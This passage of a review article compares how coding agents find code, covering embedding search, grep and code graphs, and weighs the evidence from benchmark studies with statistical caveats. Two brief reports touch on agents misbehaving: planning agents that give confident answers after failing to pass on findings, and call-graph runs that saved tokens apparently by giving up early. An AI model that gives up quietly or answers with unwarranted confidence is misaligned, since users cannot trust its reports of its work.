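Two experiments did find that agents completed more tasks with embeddings. *InfCode-C++* (2025) describes a system that fixes issues in C++ projects. Removing its semantic search reduced the number of tasks it resolved from 33 to 25 of 129 (25.58% to 19.37%). The part that writes patches stayed the same, but it was designed to work with that search tool, so removing the tool may hurt performance more than building the system without it would have. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), agents had to rewrite functions missing from the code of research papers. They passed 41.7% of tasks with embedding search, 36.1% when they explored the code themselves, and 33.3% with a search based on syntax trees. These percentages would fit a sample of 36 tasks, in which case agents with embedding search passed two more tasks than agents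 that explored the code themselves.

turbopuffer, a company that sells a search database, tested semantic search in Claude Code. Rogut (2026), in *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code*, describes the results on 50 tasks, scored against *ContextBench*'s annotations. With semantic search, the share of opened files that were relevant rose from 65% to 87%. But this version of the agent could also read only 50 lines at a time. With the reading limit alone, about four in five files were relevant, so the limit accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement. The standard version of Claude Code, which reads more widely, found the largest share of the needed files. Rogut didn't measure how many tasks the agent solved.

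Rogut looked at individual tasks and found that semantic search did better when related code used different words, as with similar features written for several databases. Grep did better when one good name led to the rest of the related code through imports, as `now` does in the coupon bug.

### Answering questions about a repository

Some studies ask the agent to explain code, such as how a class checks its input, instead of changing it. A language model then grades the answer against a reference. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. One searched an embedding index and read files itself. The other was a planning agent that could hand the searching to a sub-agent with grep and file reads. Both kinds were tested with the same four models.

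| Model | Correct with semantic search | Correct with planner and sub-agent | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 and $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 and $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 and $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 and $0.29 |

Overall, the agent with semantic search answered 65.2% of questions correctly and the planning agent 46.2%. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for about two thirds of this gap. Averaged over the other three models, the two agents' scores differ by less than nine points.

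The result is weak evidence about grep itself, because the planning agent also had a task list and a sub-agent. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues acknowledge that the search tools and the organisation of the agents vary together. They argue that the comparison is still useful because programmers choose between whole designs of this kind. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a single agent with grep, or a planner whose sub-agent used semantic search.

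Their analysis of the failures suggests that delegation was the main problem. In 414 of the planning agent's 990 failures, the planner and sub-agent failed to pass on or use what one of them had found. These failures made up 14.4% of its runs, more than the 12.5-point difference in failure rates between the two designs. In 91% of these cases, the agent still gave a confident answer, so a user would have had no warning. The researchers also stopped any run that reached 80 steps or 15 minutes and counted it as a failure. That limit is harder on the planning agent, which made 40 or more tool calls per question with two of the models.

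Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, introduced StackRepoQA, a set of 1,318 questions that programmers had asked on Stack Overflow about 134 Java projects. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 482 of the questions. A supervising agent could call one agent that searched files by embedding, another that queried a code graph, or both. A further agent wrote the answer. These are Claude's average scores out of 10 on questions that really concerned the project:

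| Sources for the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude's own knowledge, no repository | 6.54 |
| File search only | 5.66 |
| Code graph only | 6.12 |
| File search and code graph | 6.11 |
| File search, code graph and Claude's own knowledge | 6.95 |

The comparison between file search and the code graph comes closest to changing only the search tool, since the supervisor and the writing agent stayed the same. The graph scored 0.46 points higher, and adding file search to it didn't raise the score further. On questions unrelated to the project, the graph scored only 0.03 points higher, so its advantage probably came from the code. But the file search used a general-purpose text embedding model, and one trained on code might have done better.

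The other rows also differ in whether the prompt told Claude to ignore what it already knew. That knowledge made a large difference to its scores. Without access to the repository, Claude averaged 6.59 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, and some of its answers repeated the accepted Stack Overflow answer almost word for word. Alebachew and colleagues conclude that retrieval improves answers, but GPT-4o's average fell from 6.93 with no repository to about 5.2 when it used both search agents and its own knowledge.

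### A study of chat history

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) contains no code, though people often cite it to argue that coding agents don't need embeddings. Its 116 questions are about facts from long conversations between a user and an assistant, such as a date or a preference the user mentioned. The answer is often in the text word for word, which suits grep. Sen and colleagues say the result might be different for code.

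The researchers tested five models in four harnesses: their own, Chronos, and the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The search tool either returned its results directly or saved them to a file that the agent had to open. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

| Model and harness | Embeddings, direct | Grep, direct | Embeddings, file | Grep, file |
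|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |

When the model received search results directly, grep scored higher than embeddings in all ten combinations of model and harness. When the results went to a file, embeddings scored higher in five of the ten. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16 points lower in Claude Code than in Chronos, a larger drop than switching from grep to embeddings caused in either harness. Chronos starts every run by giving the model 15 results from an embedding search, so its grep scores don't come from grep alone.

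A second experiment varied the amount of irrelevant conversation. Its largest setting used the same questions and full histories as the first experiment, but the scores were very different. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code answered 94.0% of the questions correctly with grep, up from 76.7%. In Chronos, embeddings beat grep by 92.2% to 89.7%, reversing their order in the first experiment.

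## How code graphs are built and what their authors report

Grep can't distinguish the shop's `now` from `datetime.now()`, and semantic search may rank `clock.py` too low to be useful. A code graph can avoid both problems because an indexing program has already identified which function each call refers to. The program uses static analysis, which examines the source files without running them.

### From files to nodes and edges

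Many of these programs use Tree-sitter, an open-source parser with grammars for more than 100 languages. It produces syntax trees like those used for chunking, and it can cope with files that contain errors. Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Codebase-Memory*, describe a typical sequence of steps. For the online shop, it would go like this:

1. List the folders and files and create a node for each.
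2. Parse each file and create a node for every function and class it defines. This adds `apply_code`, `is_active` and `now`, each with an edge from the file that contains it.
3. Read the imports. `coupons.py` imports `now` from `clock.py`, so the program adds an import edge.
4. Find each call and look up the function it refers to. This adds call edges from `apply_code` to `is_active` and from `is_active` to `now`. If a class inherits from another, the program links them in the same way.
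5. Save the nodes and edges in a file or database.

The program has to collect all the definitions before it can match the calls, because a file may use something from a file that the program hasn't read yet. Liu, Lan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodexGraph* that a single pass can miss inheritance between files, so their system adds it in a second pass. The second pass also traces re-exports, where one Python file exposes a name that another file defines.

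Systems differ in what they record. Ouyang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built RepoGraph for fixing GitHub issues. Each node in its graph is a line of code that defines or uses a function or class. RepoGraph leaves out calls to built-in functions such as `len`, which would otherwise link much of the repository together. CodexGraph has nodes for variables but no edges for function calls. Its graph of the shop would not connect `is_active` to `now`, so an agent would have to read `is_active` and then look up `now` by name.

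### Matching calls to functions

Matching a call to the right function is the hardest step. Vogel and colleagues' program has six rules for this and gives each resulting edge a confidence score:

| How the program finds the function | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Exact match through the file's imports | 0.95 |
| Exact match in the same module | 0.90 |
| Partial match with an imported module's path | 0.85 |
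| Only function in the project with that name | 0.75 |
| Best of several candidates, judged by path | 0.55 |
| Similar spelling | 0.30–0.40 |

The researchers estimate that the three rules with the highest confidence handle about 80% of calls in well-structured projects. The other rules are closer to guesses. For example, the shop's code might call `timer.now()`, where `timer` comes from an outside library. If the project's only function called `now` is in `clock.py`, the fourth rule could wrongly link the call to that function.

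### What static analysis misses

Sometimes the target of a call depends on how the program runs. *Semantic Navigation for Issue Localization in Code Repository* (2026) gives the example of `obj.run()`, where the syntax shows a call but doesn't determine which version of `run` it reaches. If the shop had several kinds of discount, each with its own `apply` method, `discount.apply(order)` could call any of them. A program can also choose a function by a name stored as text, which leaves no ordinary call to find.

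Configuration files cause a similar problem. A settings file might name the function that handles discounts, while no Python file imports or calls it directly. The LARGER system (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds edges to configuration files, but assigns them a confidence of only 0.5, compared with 0.6 for edges to documentation and 0.75 for edges to tests.

Each programming language also needs its own parser and rules. *LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) covered only Python, and *Multi-CoLoR* (2026) needed language-specific parsers to extend LocAgent's graph to other languages. Even with the right parsers, a graph can miss connections between languages. If the shop's checkout page is written in JavaScript, it probably reaches `apply_code` by sending a request to a web address, not by calling the function. Vogel and colleagues' program matches such addresses to the functions that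 handle them, but it needs separate code for each web framework.

### Keeping the graph up to date

The time needed to build a graph ranges from seconds to hours. CodexGraph took an average of 5 hours and 12 minutes for repositories from SWE-bench, which had about 312 Python files each. It also ran out of memory on 43 tasks from SymPy, a mathematics library. Vogel and colleagues indexed Django in about six seconds and the Linux kernel, which has 28 million lines of code, in about three minutes.

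After an edit, a program can reparse only the changed file. Vogel and colleagues' system detects changes with hashes, as Cursor's does, and updates its graph in about 1.2 seconds. But an edit can also affect edges from files that haven't changed. If an agent renames `now` in `clock.py`, the call in `coupons.py` no longer matches any definition.

Hu and colleagues report a much larger time saving from updating. For the data library pandas, rebuilding the graph took a median of 254 seconds, while adapting a stored graph to a different commit took 53 milliseconds. But by their description, the timed update processed only files that existed in just one of the two versions. A file present in both would apparently keep its old edges even if its code had changed, so the update doesn't produce the same graph as a full rebuild.

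### Finding and ranking nodes

A graph search usually begins with a text search. For the coupon issue, the word "coupon" matches `apply_code` and `is_active`, which become the starting points, or seeds. The program then follows edges from the seeds. In a large repository this quickly reaches too much code, so the program has to rank the results.

One way to rank them is a random walk with restart. Imagine a marker that moves along the graph's edges at random, in either direction. At each step there is a 20% chance that it jumps back to one of the seeds instead. A node's score is the share of time that the marker spends there in the long run:

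score(*v*) = 0.2 × *r*(*v*) + 0.8 × Σ score(*u*) / *d*(*u*)

The sum runs over the neighbours *u* of node *v*, and *d*(*u*) is the number of edges at *u*. The restart term *r*(*v*) is the chance that a jump lands on *v*, which is 0.5 for each seed and 0 for `now`. If we ignore the rest of the shop's code, the three functions form a chain, with `is_active` in the middle:

- `apply_code` = 0.1 + 0.4 × `is_active`
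- `is_active` = 0.1 + 0.8 × (`apply_code` + `now`)
- `now` = 0.4 × `is_active`

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives `is_active` = 0.18 + 0.64 × `is_active`, so `is_active` scores 0.5. `apply_code` then scores 0.3 and `now` scores 0.2. BM25 gave `clock.py` a score of zero because it shares no words with the issue, but the walk reaches `now` through its connection to `is_active`.

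The walk also gives higher scores to functions with many connections. If nine more functions called `now` and had no other edges, the score of `now` would rise to 0.28 and that of `apply_code` would fall to 0.22. This helps with the coupon bug, but it would also raise the score of a logging function that half the project calls.

LARGER uses simpler rules. It drops edges with confidence below 0.5 and keeps at most ten neighbours for each match. It also gives priority to neighbours from the same cluster, a group of files with many connections to one another.

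### Ways of giving the graph to an agent

The open-source coding tool Aider uses its graph to write a short map of the repository for the model. It ranks code with PageRank, a random walk of the same family that Google first used to rank web pages. The map lists the most important definitions without their full code. For the shop, it might look like this:

```
checkout.py: apply_code(order, code)
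coupons.py:  is_active(coupon)
clock.py:    now()
```

Vogel and colleagues report that a map like this takes up about 1,000 tokens. The model can see from it that `clock.py` exists, but still has to open `coupons.py` to see the connection to `now`.

RepoGraph instead returns the neighbourhood of a search term, meaning the lines of code within one or two edges of it. An agent can request this with a search command, while a system with a fixed sequence of steps adds it to the prompt automatically. Ouyang and colleagues tested different sizes with Agentless on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite:

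| Graph content in the prompt | Average tokens added | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82 |
| One edge away | 2,311 | 89 |
| One edge away, summarized by a model | 718 | 85 |
| Two edges away | 10,505 | 78 |
| Two edges away, summarized by a model | 1,229 | 86 |

The system solved fewer tasks when given the larger neighbourhood in full than it did without a graph. The differences are small enough to be partly chance, but they fit the other evidence that extra code can distract a model.

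CodexGraph lets the agent search a database with Cypher, a query language for graphs. This query would return the name and code of every function in `coupons.py`:

```
MATCH (m:MODULE {name: 'coupons'})-[:CONTAINS]->(f:FUNCTION)
RETURN f.name, f.code
```

A query can combine several conditions, such as finding every class in a module that has a certain method. But the model has to write valid queries, and a query with a mistake may return nothing. In CodexGraph, the main model therefore writes its request in ordinary English, and a second model call translates it into Cypher.

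LocAgent replaces the query language with three tools. One finds functions and classes by keyword, one follows chosen kinds of edges for a chosen number of steps, and one returns the full code of a result. For the coupon issue, an agent could search for "coupon" and then follow the calls from `apply_code` for two steps to reach `now`. The second tool displays the connections as an indented tree, which shows the model the path from `apply_code` to `now`.

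Vogel and colleagues provide 14 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect outside tools to an agent. They compared an agent that used these tools with one that searched and read files, both running Claude Opus 4.6. On questions about 31 repositories, each in a different language, the graph agent used about 1,000 tokens per question, compared with 10,000 for the file-reading agent. Its answers were worse, with an average quality score of 0.83 compared with 0.92. The first author graded the answers. The graph stores relations and not source code, so it is a poor substitute for reading the files when a question depends on exact lines. The graph agent did worst on a C project that relied heavily on macros, shorthand that the compiler expands into code, because the syntax trees don't represent them. It scored 0.58 on that project, compared with 1.00 for the file-reading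 agent.

Prometheus, which narrowly led the *ContextBench* comparison in tasks resolved, combines a graph of code in several languages with a memory that its agents share.

With LARGER, the agent doesn't need to learn any new tools. It runs grep as usual, and the harness adds related files from the graph to the results. A search for `coupon` would return the matching lines along with a note that `is_active` calls `now` in `clock.py`. These notes take up space, so they have to save the agent some searching. If an ordinary search step costs *C* tokens and the notes add *D*, the agent saves tokens overall only if it needs fewer steps by a share of more than

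*D* / (*C* + *D*)

For example, adding 500 tokens to a 5,000-token step pays off if the agent can skip more than 9% of its steps.

### Build and test structure

An agent that has fixed `now` still needs to know how to build the shop and which tests to run. Calls and imports may not show this, because much of it is in build files. Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai (2026), in *Repository Intelligence Graph*, put this information in a separate graph. The nodes include the programs and libraries that the project builds, its tests and the outside packages it uses. The edges record which parts depend on which, and which tests cover them. For projects built with CMake, an extractor gets most of this from CMake's records, so it doesn't have to guess from the source code.

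The researchers put the whole graph, about 5,200 tokens on average, into the agent's context. They asked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex 30 questions about each of eight repositories, such as which components a failed build would affect. Average accuracy rose from 86.8% to 96.5%, and the agents took 53.9% less time. Accuracy improved most in a project that mixed TypeScript, Rust, Go and Python, rising from 67.8% to 84.4%.

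The test favoured the graph, because the researchers wrote the questions so that the graph's contents could answer them. Seven of the eight repositories were also made for the study, and the researchers built five of the graphs by hand. No agent had to change any code. With the graph, Cursor got four questions wrong that it had answered correctly without one. It listed only the direct dependents when asked for everything that a failure would affect. In one of these cases, it gave the full answer once the researchers told it to follow every chain of dependencies to the end.

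Cherny-Shahar and Yehudai note that any other format with the same information should work as well. Their result therefore supports giving agents facts about the build, as a graph or in another format.

### The reported gains

RepoGraph, CodexGraph and LocAgent ran their main tests on models from 2024, so their results are mostly of historical interest. LARGER's comparison used GPT-5.2. The table compares one main result for each system with that of a strong competitor using the same model.

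| System and model | Competitor | What the study measured | Competitor's result | Result with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoGraph, GPT-4o | Agentless without the graph | Tasks resolved, out of 300 | 82 | 89 |
| CodexGraph, GPT-4o | AutoCodeRover | Tasks resolved, out of 257 | 59 | 59 |
| LocAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands | All files to change in the top five, 274 issues | 90.2% | 94.2% |
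| LARGER, GPT-5.2 | Codex | All files to change in the top five, 1,100 issues | 50.0% | 55.7% |

Ouyang and colleagues report that RepoGraph improved four existing systems by an average of 32.8%. Most of that average comes from a simple BM25 system, which doubled its solved tasks from 8 to 16. The other three improved by 6 or 7 tasks each, or about 11% on average. With RepoGraph added, Agentless solved 12 tasks it had previously missed and failed 5 it had previously solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven across 17 tasks would occur about one time in seven. But all four systems improved, which makes it less likely that the whole effect is chance.

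CodexGraph tied with AutoCodeRover, an agent that searches for classes and functions by name, but used about a third more tokens. It did better at code completion, reproducing 27.9% of lines exactly, compared with 21.2% for both AutoCodeRover and BM25. With a weaker model, Qwen2-72B, CodexGraph solved 2% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, while AutoCodeRover solved 9%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much an agent has to manage at once, since an early mistake can spoil every later step.

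LocAgent's better localization led to few additional fixes. Chen and colleagues passed its results, in place of Agentless's own, to the part of Agentless that writes patches. The top five results included every function that needed changing for 73.4% of issues, up from 58.4%. The resolution rate rose only from 26.3% to 27.9%, or by about four issues. With ten attempts at each issue, using LocAgent's results raised the rate from 33.6% to 37.6%.

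On LARGER's main benchmark, the agent also finished faster than Codex, in 100 seconds instead of 140, and used 32% fewer tokens. Its lead over Codex was larger on a second benchmark, LocBench, at 87.0% to 74.1%. That result is less reliable because a third of the LARGER runs failed with login errors, so the time and token figures, and possibly the accuracy, cover only 374 of the 560 issues. The paper also gives two very different scores for OpenHands on LocBench, 67.5% and 35.9%. It doesn't test whether LARGER helps agents fix bugs, but on 90 test-writing tasks LARGER scored 37.8% and Codex 32.2%.

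### What changed along with the graph

These comparisons don't show how much of each gain comes from the graph. LocAgent differs from OpenHands in its search tools and in having a prompt with step-by-step instructions for tracing a bug. It also combines the rankings from several attempts, which could improve accuracy with or without a graph.

Chen and colleagues ran LocAgent with a small Qwen model and removed its tools one at a time. With all the tools, its top ten functions included every one that needed changing for 71.5% of issues. That share fell to 66.1% without the tool for following edges and to 53.3% without keyword search. Both drops may be exaggerated, because the researchers had trained the model on runs in which all the tools were available.

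CodexGraph uses a second model call to translate the main model's requests into Cypher, and this step mattered more than the graph's edges. On the code-completion test, GPT-4o's score fell from 27.9% to 16.4% when it couldn't use edges in its queries, and to 8.3% when the main model had to write the Cypher itself. The gain over BM25 therefore depended on the second model call as well as the graph.

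The on-and-off test of LARGER comes closer to isolating the graph's effect. Without the added neighbours, the share of issues with all the right files in the top five fell from 55.7% to 48.2%. With the confidence scores and clusters also removed, it fell to 46.8%, which is below Codex's 50.0%. But the prompt for the full system also included advice to treat closely connected files as strong candidates for changes. Some of the gain could come from that advice, which might lead an agent to check more files even without a graph.

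A system's results can also change when another team runs it. Chen and colleagues reported that, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LocAgent found all the right files in its top five for 83.4% of LocBench issues, ahead of OpenHands at 79.8%. When Hu and colleagues ran LocAgent on the same benchmark with the newer GPT-5.2, it scored 65.3%, below several agents that had no graph. They take this as evidence that the way an agent receives graph information matters more than having a graph. The model and the setup changed too, so the reversal could have other causes.

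## Experiments that compare code graphs under one agent

To measure what a code graph contributes, a study has to keep the agent and the model fixed and change only how the agent sees the repository. Two studies come close to this. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code one of five maps of the repository, or none. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) wrote the graph into the source files as comments, which OpenAI's Codex read as ordinary text.

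### Five maps of the same code

Sepidband and colleagues ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, at a low effort setting. Before each run, a program indexed the repository and built one of the maps, which the agent could query through MCP.

| Map | What it connects | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | Files to the classes and functions they define | `clock.py` contains `now` |
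| Call graph | Functions to the functions they call | `is_active` calls `now` |
| Dependencies | Files to the files they import | `coupons.py` imports `clock.py` |
| Documentation | Nothing | Only function signatures, since the code has no comments |
| Hybrid | Files and functions, by all three kinds of link | All three links above |

The documentation map searches comments, signatures and docstrings (descriptions that programmers write inside functions). It's meant for queries in ordinary words. If `now` had the docstring "current time for expiry checks", a query about expiry could find it directly.

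All the maps use BM25 to find starting points. The documentation map contains no graph, but the other four then follow their links and rank the results by a random walk. Every map returns source code along with names, so an agent often doesn't need to open the file afterwards. Even the documentation map is therefore a considerable change from grep.

The agent without a map had Claude Code's ordinary tools for searching, reading and running commands. Each version attempted each task once.

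### Finding faulty files in the Linux kernel

The maps helped most on LinuxFLBench, a benchmark that Zhou, Huang and colleagues built from 250 bug reports by Linux kernel users (*Taming System Complexity*, 2025). Each bug's accepted fix changed exactly one source file. The agent has to list up to ten files that might be that file, but doesn't have to fix the bug. The average kernel version in the benchmark has 28,808 files and 11.5 million lines, about 26 times as many lines as the average SWE-bench repository. In 2025 the best of three agents running GPT-4o listed the faulty file for 58.4% of the reports.

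Sepidband and colleagues used 152 of the reports. The fourth column shows the number of bugs for which only the agent with the map listed the right file, followed by the number for which only the agent without a map did.

| Map | Right file ranked first | Right file in top ten | Gained and lost | Tokens per task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 109 | – | 1,008,000 | 67 s |
| Syntax tree | 80 | 115 | 17 and 11 | 755,000 | 105 s |
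| Call graph | 87 | 117 | 17 and 9 | 683,000 | 105 s |
| Dependencies | 87 | 115 | 17 and 11 | 628,000 | 88 s |
| Documentation | 89 | 117 | 17 and 9 | 663,000 | 106 s |
| Hybrid | 80 | 126 | 17 and 0 | 611,000 | 82 s |

Top-ten recall rose from 0.717 without a map to between 0.757 and 0.829 with one. For four of the maps, the rise could easily be chance. If a coin toss decided each bug on which the agents with and without a map disagreed, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 9 would occur about one time in six, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 11 about one time in three. The hybrid map's split of 17 to 0 would occur only about once in 65,000 times, so its advantage is statistically significant by any ordinary standard. It's a little surprising that the hybrid map lost no bugs, because rerunning an agent tends to lose a few tasks as well as gain some, so a second run would be worth having.

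With the documentation map, the agent found as many of the faulty files as with the call graph, and slightly more than with the syntax and dependency maps. This suggests that much of the benefit of those three maps comes from ranked search that returns whole functions, and less from their links. The hybrid map's results are the best evidence that links add to this benefit.

However, the hybrid map's advantage is limited to the longer list. With it, the agent ranked the right file first for 80 bugs, seven fewer than with no map. Listing more files also raises top-ten recall, and the study doesn't report how many files each version listed.

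The drop in tokens, from 25% to 39%, is much harder to attribute to chance. The agent used fewer tokens with each map on at least 109 of the 152 bugs. Without a map, it made about 25 calls to its ordinary tools per bug. With one, it made 9 to 13 map queries and hardly any other calls. Runs with a map still took 15 to 39 seconds longer. The token totals count cached tokens the same as new ones and leave out the cost of building the maps, so the bill may not fall by the same percentage.

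Token use on individual bugs also differed widely from the averages. On one bug, the agent with the documentation map used 15% as many tokens as the agent without a map. On another, where the bug report named the faulty file, the agent with the map used 27.7 times as many, because it kept querying the map about a file it had already found.

### A bug that call edges found and one that they hid

In kernel bug 14053, a machine froze while copying files to a network drive. The fault was in `net/sunrpc/clnt.c`, part of the layer that the network file system uses to send requests to other machines. The bug report described a file system problem, which pointed to the wrong directory, much as the coupon issue points away from `clock.py`. The call graph connected the file system's code to the lower layer, and with it the agent ranked `clnt.c` ninth. With the syntax and dependency maps, the agent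 never got beyond the file system's directory. Without a map, it took 42 actions and missed the file.

Ranking the buggy file ninth counts as a success here, but an agent fixing the bug would first have to rule out the eight files ranked above it.

In kernel bug 5093, a Wi-Fi card hung when the computer went to sleep. The fault was in the card's driver, `drivers/net/wireless/atmel.c`. The agent with the call graph followed it through functions for loading firmware and waking devices, and into general power-management code. The graph's edges never reached the driver, because it loads its firmware without a direct call. The agent without a map searched for keywords and ranked `atmel.c` first.

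Two of the researchers read the records of every bug on which the agents' results differed. They concluded that in all 17 of the call graph's gains, the fault was in a caller or callee of a function from the report, and that in five of its nine losses, the agent had drifted to the wrong neighbours, as in bug 5093. They already knew how each run had ended, which makes it easy to find an explanation that fits.

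### Repairs, security patches and tests

On the other three benchmarks, finding the code is only part of the task. The agent must also write a working fix on SWE-bench Pro, a patch for a security hole on SecBench, and a test on SWT-bench that fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code.

| Map | Repairs, out of 253 | Security patches, out of 166 | Tests, out of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124 (49.0%) | 48 (28.9%) | 72 (44.7%) |
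| Syntax tree | 128 (50.6%) | 42 (25.3%) | 73 (45.3%) |
| Call graph | 117 (46.2%) | 57 (34.3%) | 61 (37.9%) |
| Dependencies | 125 (49.4%) | 53 (31.9%) | 69 (42.9%) |
| Documentation | 112 (44.3%) | 52 (31.3%) | 76 (47.2%) |
| Hybrid | 128 (50.6%) | 49 (29.5%) | 77 (47.8%) |

None of the 15 differences from the agent without a map is clearly more than chance. The most lopsided is on security patches, where the agent with the call graph gained 18 tasks and lost 9. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so we should expect one or two among 15 comparisons.

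Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this kind of noise in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running several agents with open-weight models ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores across identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. At typical noise levels, detecting a real gain of two points would take about nine runs of each version. Sepidband and colleagues had one run and at most 253 tasks, so their study could easily have missed a gain or loss of a few points.

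The evidence is stronger that the maps saved effort on repairs. With a map, the agent used 17% to 26% fewer tokens on SWE-bench Pro and finished in 194 to 209 seconds instead of 269. In one task from Ansible, a tool for managing servers, a single query to the dependency map returned the whole module that needed changing and its test. The agent finished that task in 18 turns, instead of about 80 without the map.

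Across the five maps, agents with a map failed 124 repairs that the agent without one had solved. In 100 of these, the agent found the right place but wrote the wrong patch, so a better map could not have prevented the failure. Some other repairs required changes that none of the maps covered, such as creating a new file, editing a settings file, or replacing a phrase throughout the project.

Security patching seems well suited to a call graph, because a SecBench task often includes a crash report that lists the chain of functions running when the program crashed. One crash was in gpac, a program for processing video. The agent without a map added a size limit near the crash, but the program still failed. With the call graph, the agent followed the chain up to the code that prepares each video frame and fixed the bug with one line.

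The hybrid map contains the same call edges as the call graph, but the agent produced eight fewer patches with it. Sepidband and colleagues suggest that the map's extra material made the call chain less noticeable. But the agent edited the same file both times in 14 of the 18 tasks that it solved with the call graph and failed with the hybrid map. Ordinary variation in how the agent writes patches would produce much the same pattern.

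Security patching also took at least twice as long with any of the maps (136 to 290 seconds) as without one (66 seconds). The call graph lowered average token use by 10%, but part of that drop may have come from the agent giving up early. The researchers label 51 of the 79 call-graph runs that used fewer tokens "abstention-cheapness".

On SWT-bench, every map increased both token use and time. Finding the code is rarely the hard part of writing a test. An agent could locate `is_active` with any of the maps, but its test would pass on the broken shop unless the test set the clock to an hour when the expiry has passed in UTC or New York time but not both.

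### Agents that have to be told to use a graph

Sepidband and colleagues also instructed the agents that had a map to use it. On SWE-bench Pro, a script made the agent query the map once before it could read files in the usual way. The experiment therefore compares an agent that has a map and instructions to start with it against an agent that has neither. The drop in file reading is partly due to those instructions. They might also explain some of the extra recall on kernel bugs, since anything that makes an agent search for longer can help, as the random starting files did in Qin and Xie's experiment. A stricter baseline would have told the agent without a map to search just as thoroughly.

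The researchers had a practical reason to give instructions, because agents often ignore graph tools. In a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks, Lin and colleagues gave an agent an optional call-graph tool, and it mostly used grep instead. In *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, Paipuru (2026) told Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 to query a graph before editing, but it skipped the tool in 51 of 88 runs.

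Paipuru sorted 30 tasks by how an agent could find the files. On ten tasks with hidden dependencies, where the files shared almost no words with the request, the graph raised the share of needed files that the agent opened from 76.2% to 99.4%. The graph brought no improvement on the other 20 tasks, and the agent never used it on the ten whose files were connected by chains of imports. The gain on hidden dependencies comes partly from the experiment's design, because the prompt also included an instruction to read every file that the graph returned. Paipuru used one small web application with 40 source files and didn't check whether the edits worked.

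### A popular graph tool and the bill

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, tested whether a code graph saves money. They used CodeGraph, a widely used open-source tool, with Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 and with mini-SWE-agent on three models. They tested the agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 87 from SWE-bench Pro. They also ran every agent three times without the graph to measure how much its results varied from run to run, which makes their comparison more reliable than most.

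Success rates stayed within or close to normal variation in seven of the eight combinations of agent and benchmark. In the other, mini-SWE-agent with Qwen-3.5 Plus on SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose by 5.3 percentage points. The graph didn't clearly lower costs in any combination, and it clearly raised them in four, by 8% to 28%.

With CodeGraph, Claude Code cost 12% more to run on SWE-bench Pro, although the total number of tokens hardly changed. The cost rose because Claude Code normally hands much of the searching to sub-agents on the cheaper Haiku 4.5, but with CodeGraph it stopped using them. Sonnet 4.6 did the searching instead, at three times the price per token. Each graph query also returned 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary search or file read.

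Sepidband and colleagues would not have seen this effect because they ran everything on Haiku and limited Claude Code's built-in tools to six basic ones, which didn't include sub-agents. Their token savings may not carry over to Claude Code in its usual form.

The agents also made little direct use of CodeGraph's edges. Less than 2% of Claude Code's queries and 3% to 7% of mini-SWE-agent's were about callers, callees or the effects of a change. Most queries were for the source code of a named function, so the agents mainly used the graph as another way to read files. In Claude Code, the results also included callers and dependencies, so the model saw some relations without querying for them.

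### Writing the graph into the source files

Lin and colleagues avoided the problem of unused tools by not adding one. Their program, CodeAnchor, analyses a Python repository and inserts a comment above each function and class. In the shop, it could add this to `clock.py`:

```python
# === Function Annotation ===
# function now
# used by: coupons.py:is_active
# === Function Annotation ===
def now():
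    return datetime.now()
```

The file now contains the word "coupon", so the agent's first grep would find it. Other comments list the functions that a function calls, a class's base classes, and imports. The agent's prompt doesn't mention the comments, so agents with and without them have the same model, tools and instructions. This makes the comparison cleaner than one where only some agents are told to use a map. Generating the comments took between 7 seconds and about two minutes for four repositories.

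The researchers chose Codex as their agent after comparing it with LocAgent on 274 issues from SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.1-codex for both. An answer counted as correct if its top five functions included every function the accepted fix changed. LocAgent was correct on 59.5% of the issues, and Codex, which searched with grep, was correct on 83.2%. The gap of 65 issues is far too large to be due to chance.

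The result shows that a strong model with grep can beat a specialised graph agent by a wide margin, and it sets a high starting point for the comments to improve on. It doesn't prove that graphs are worse than grep, because the two agents differ in much more than their search tools. OpenAI makes both Codex and the model, which probably favours Codex. LocAgent's developers had reported 73.4% with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so LocAgent may simply work badly with GPT-5.1-codex.

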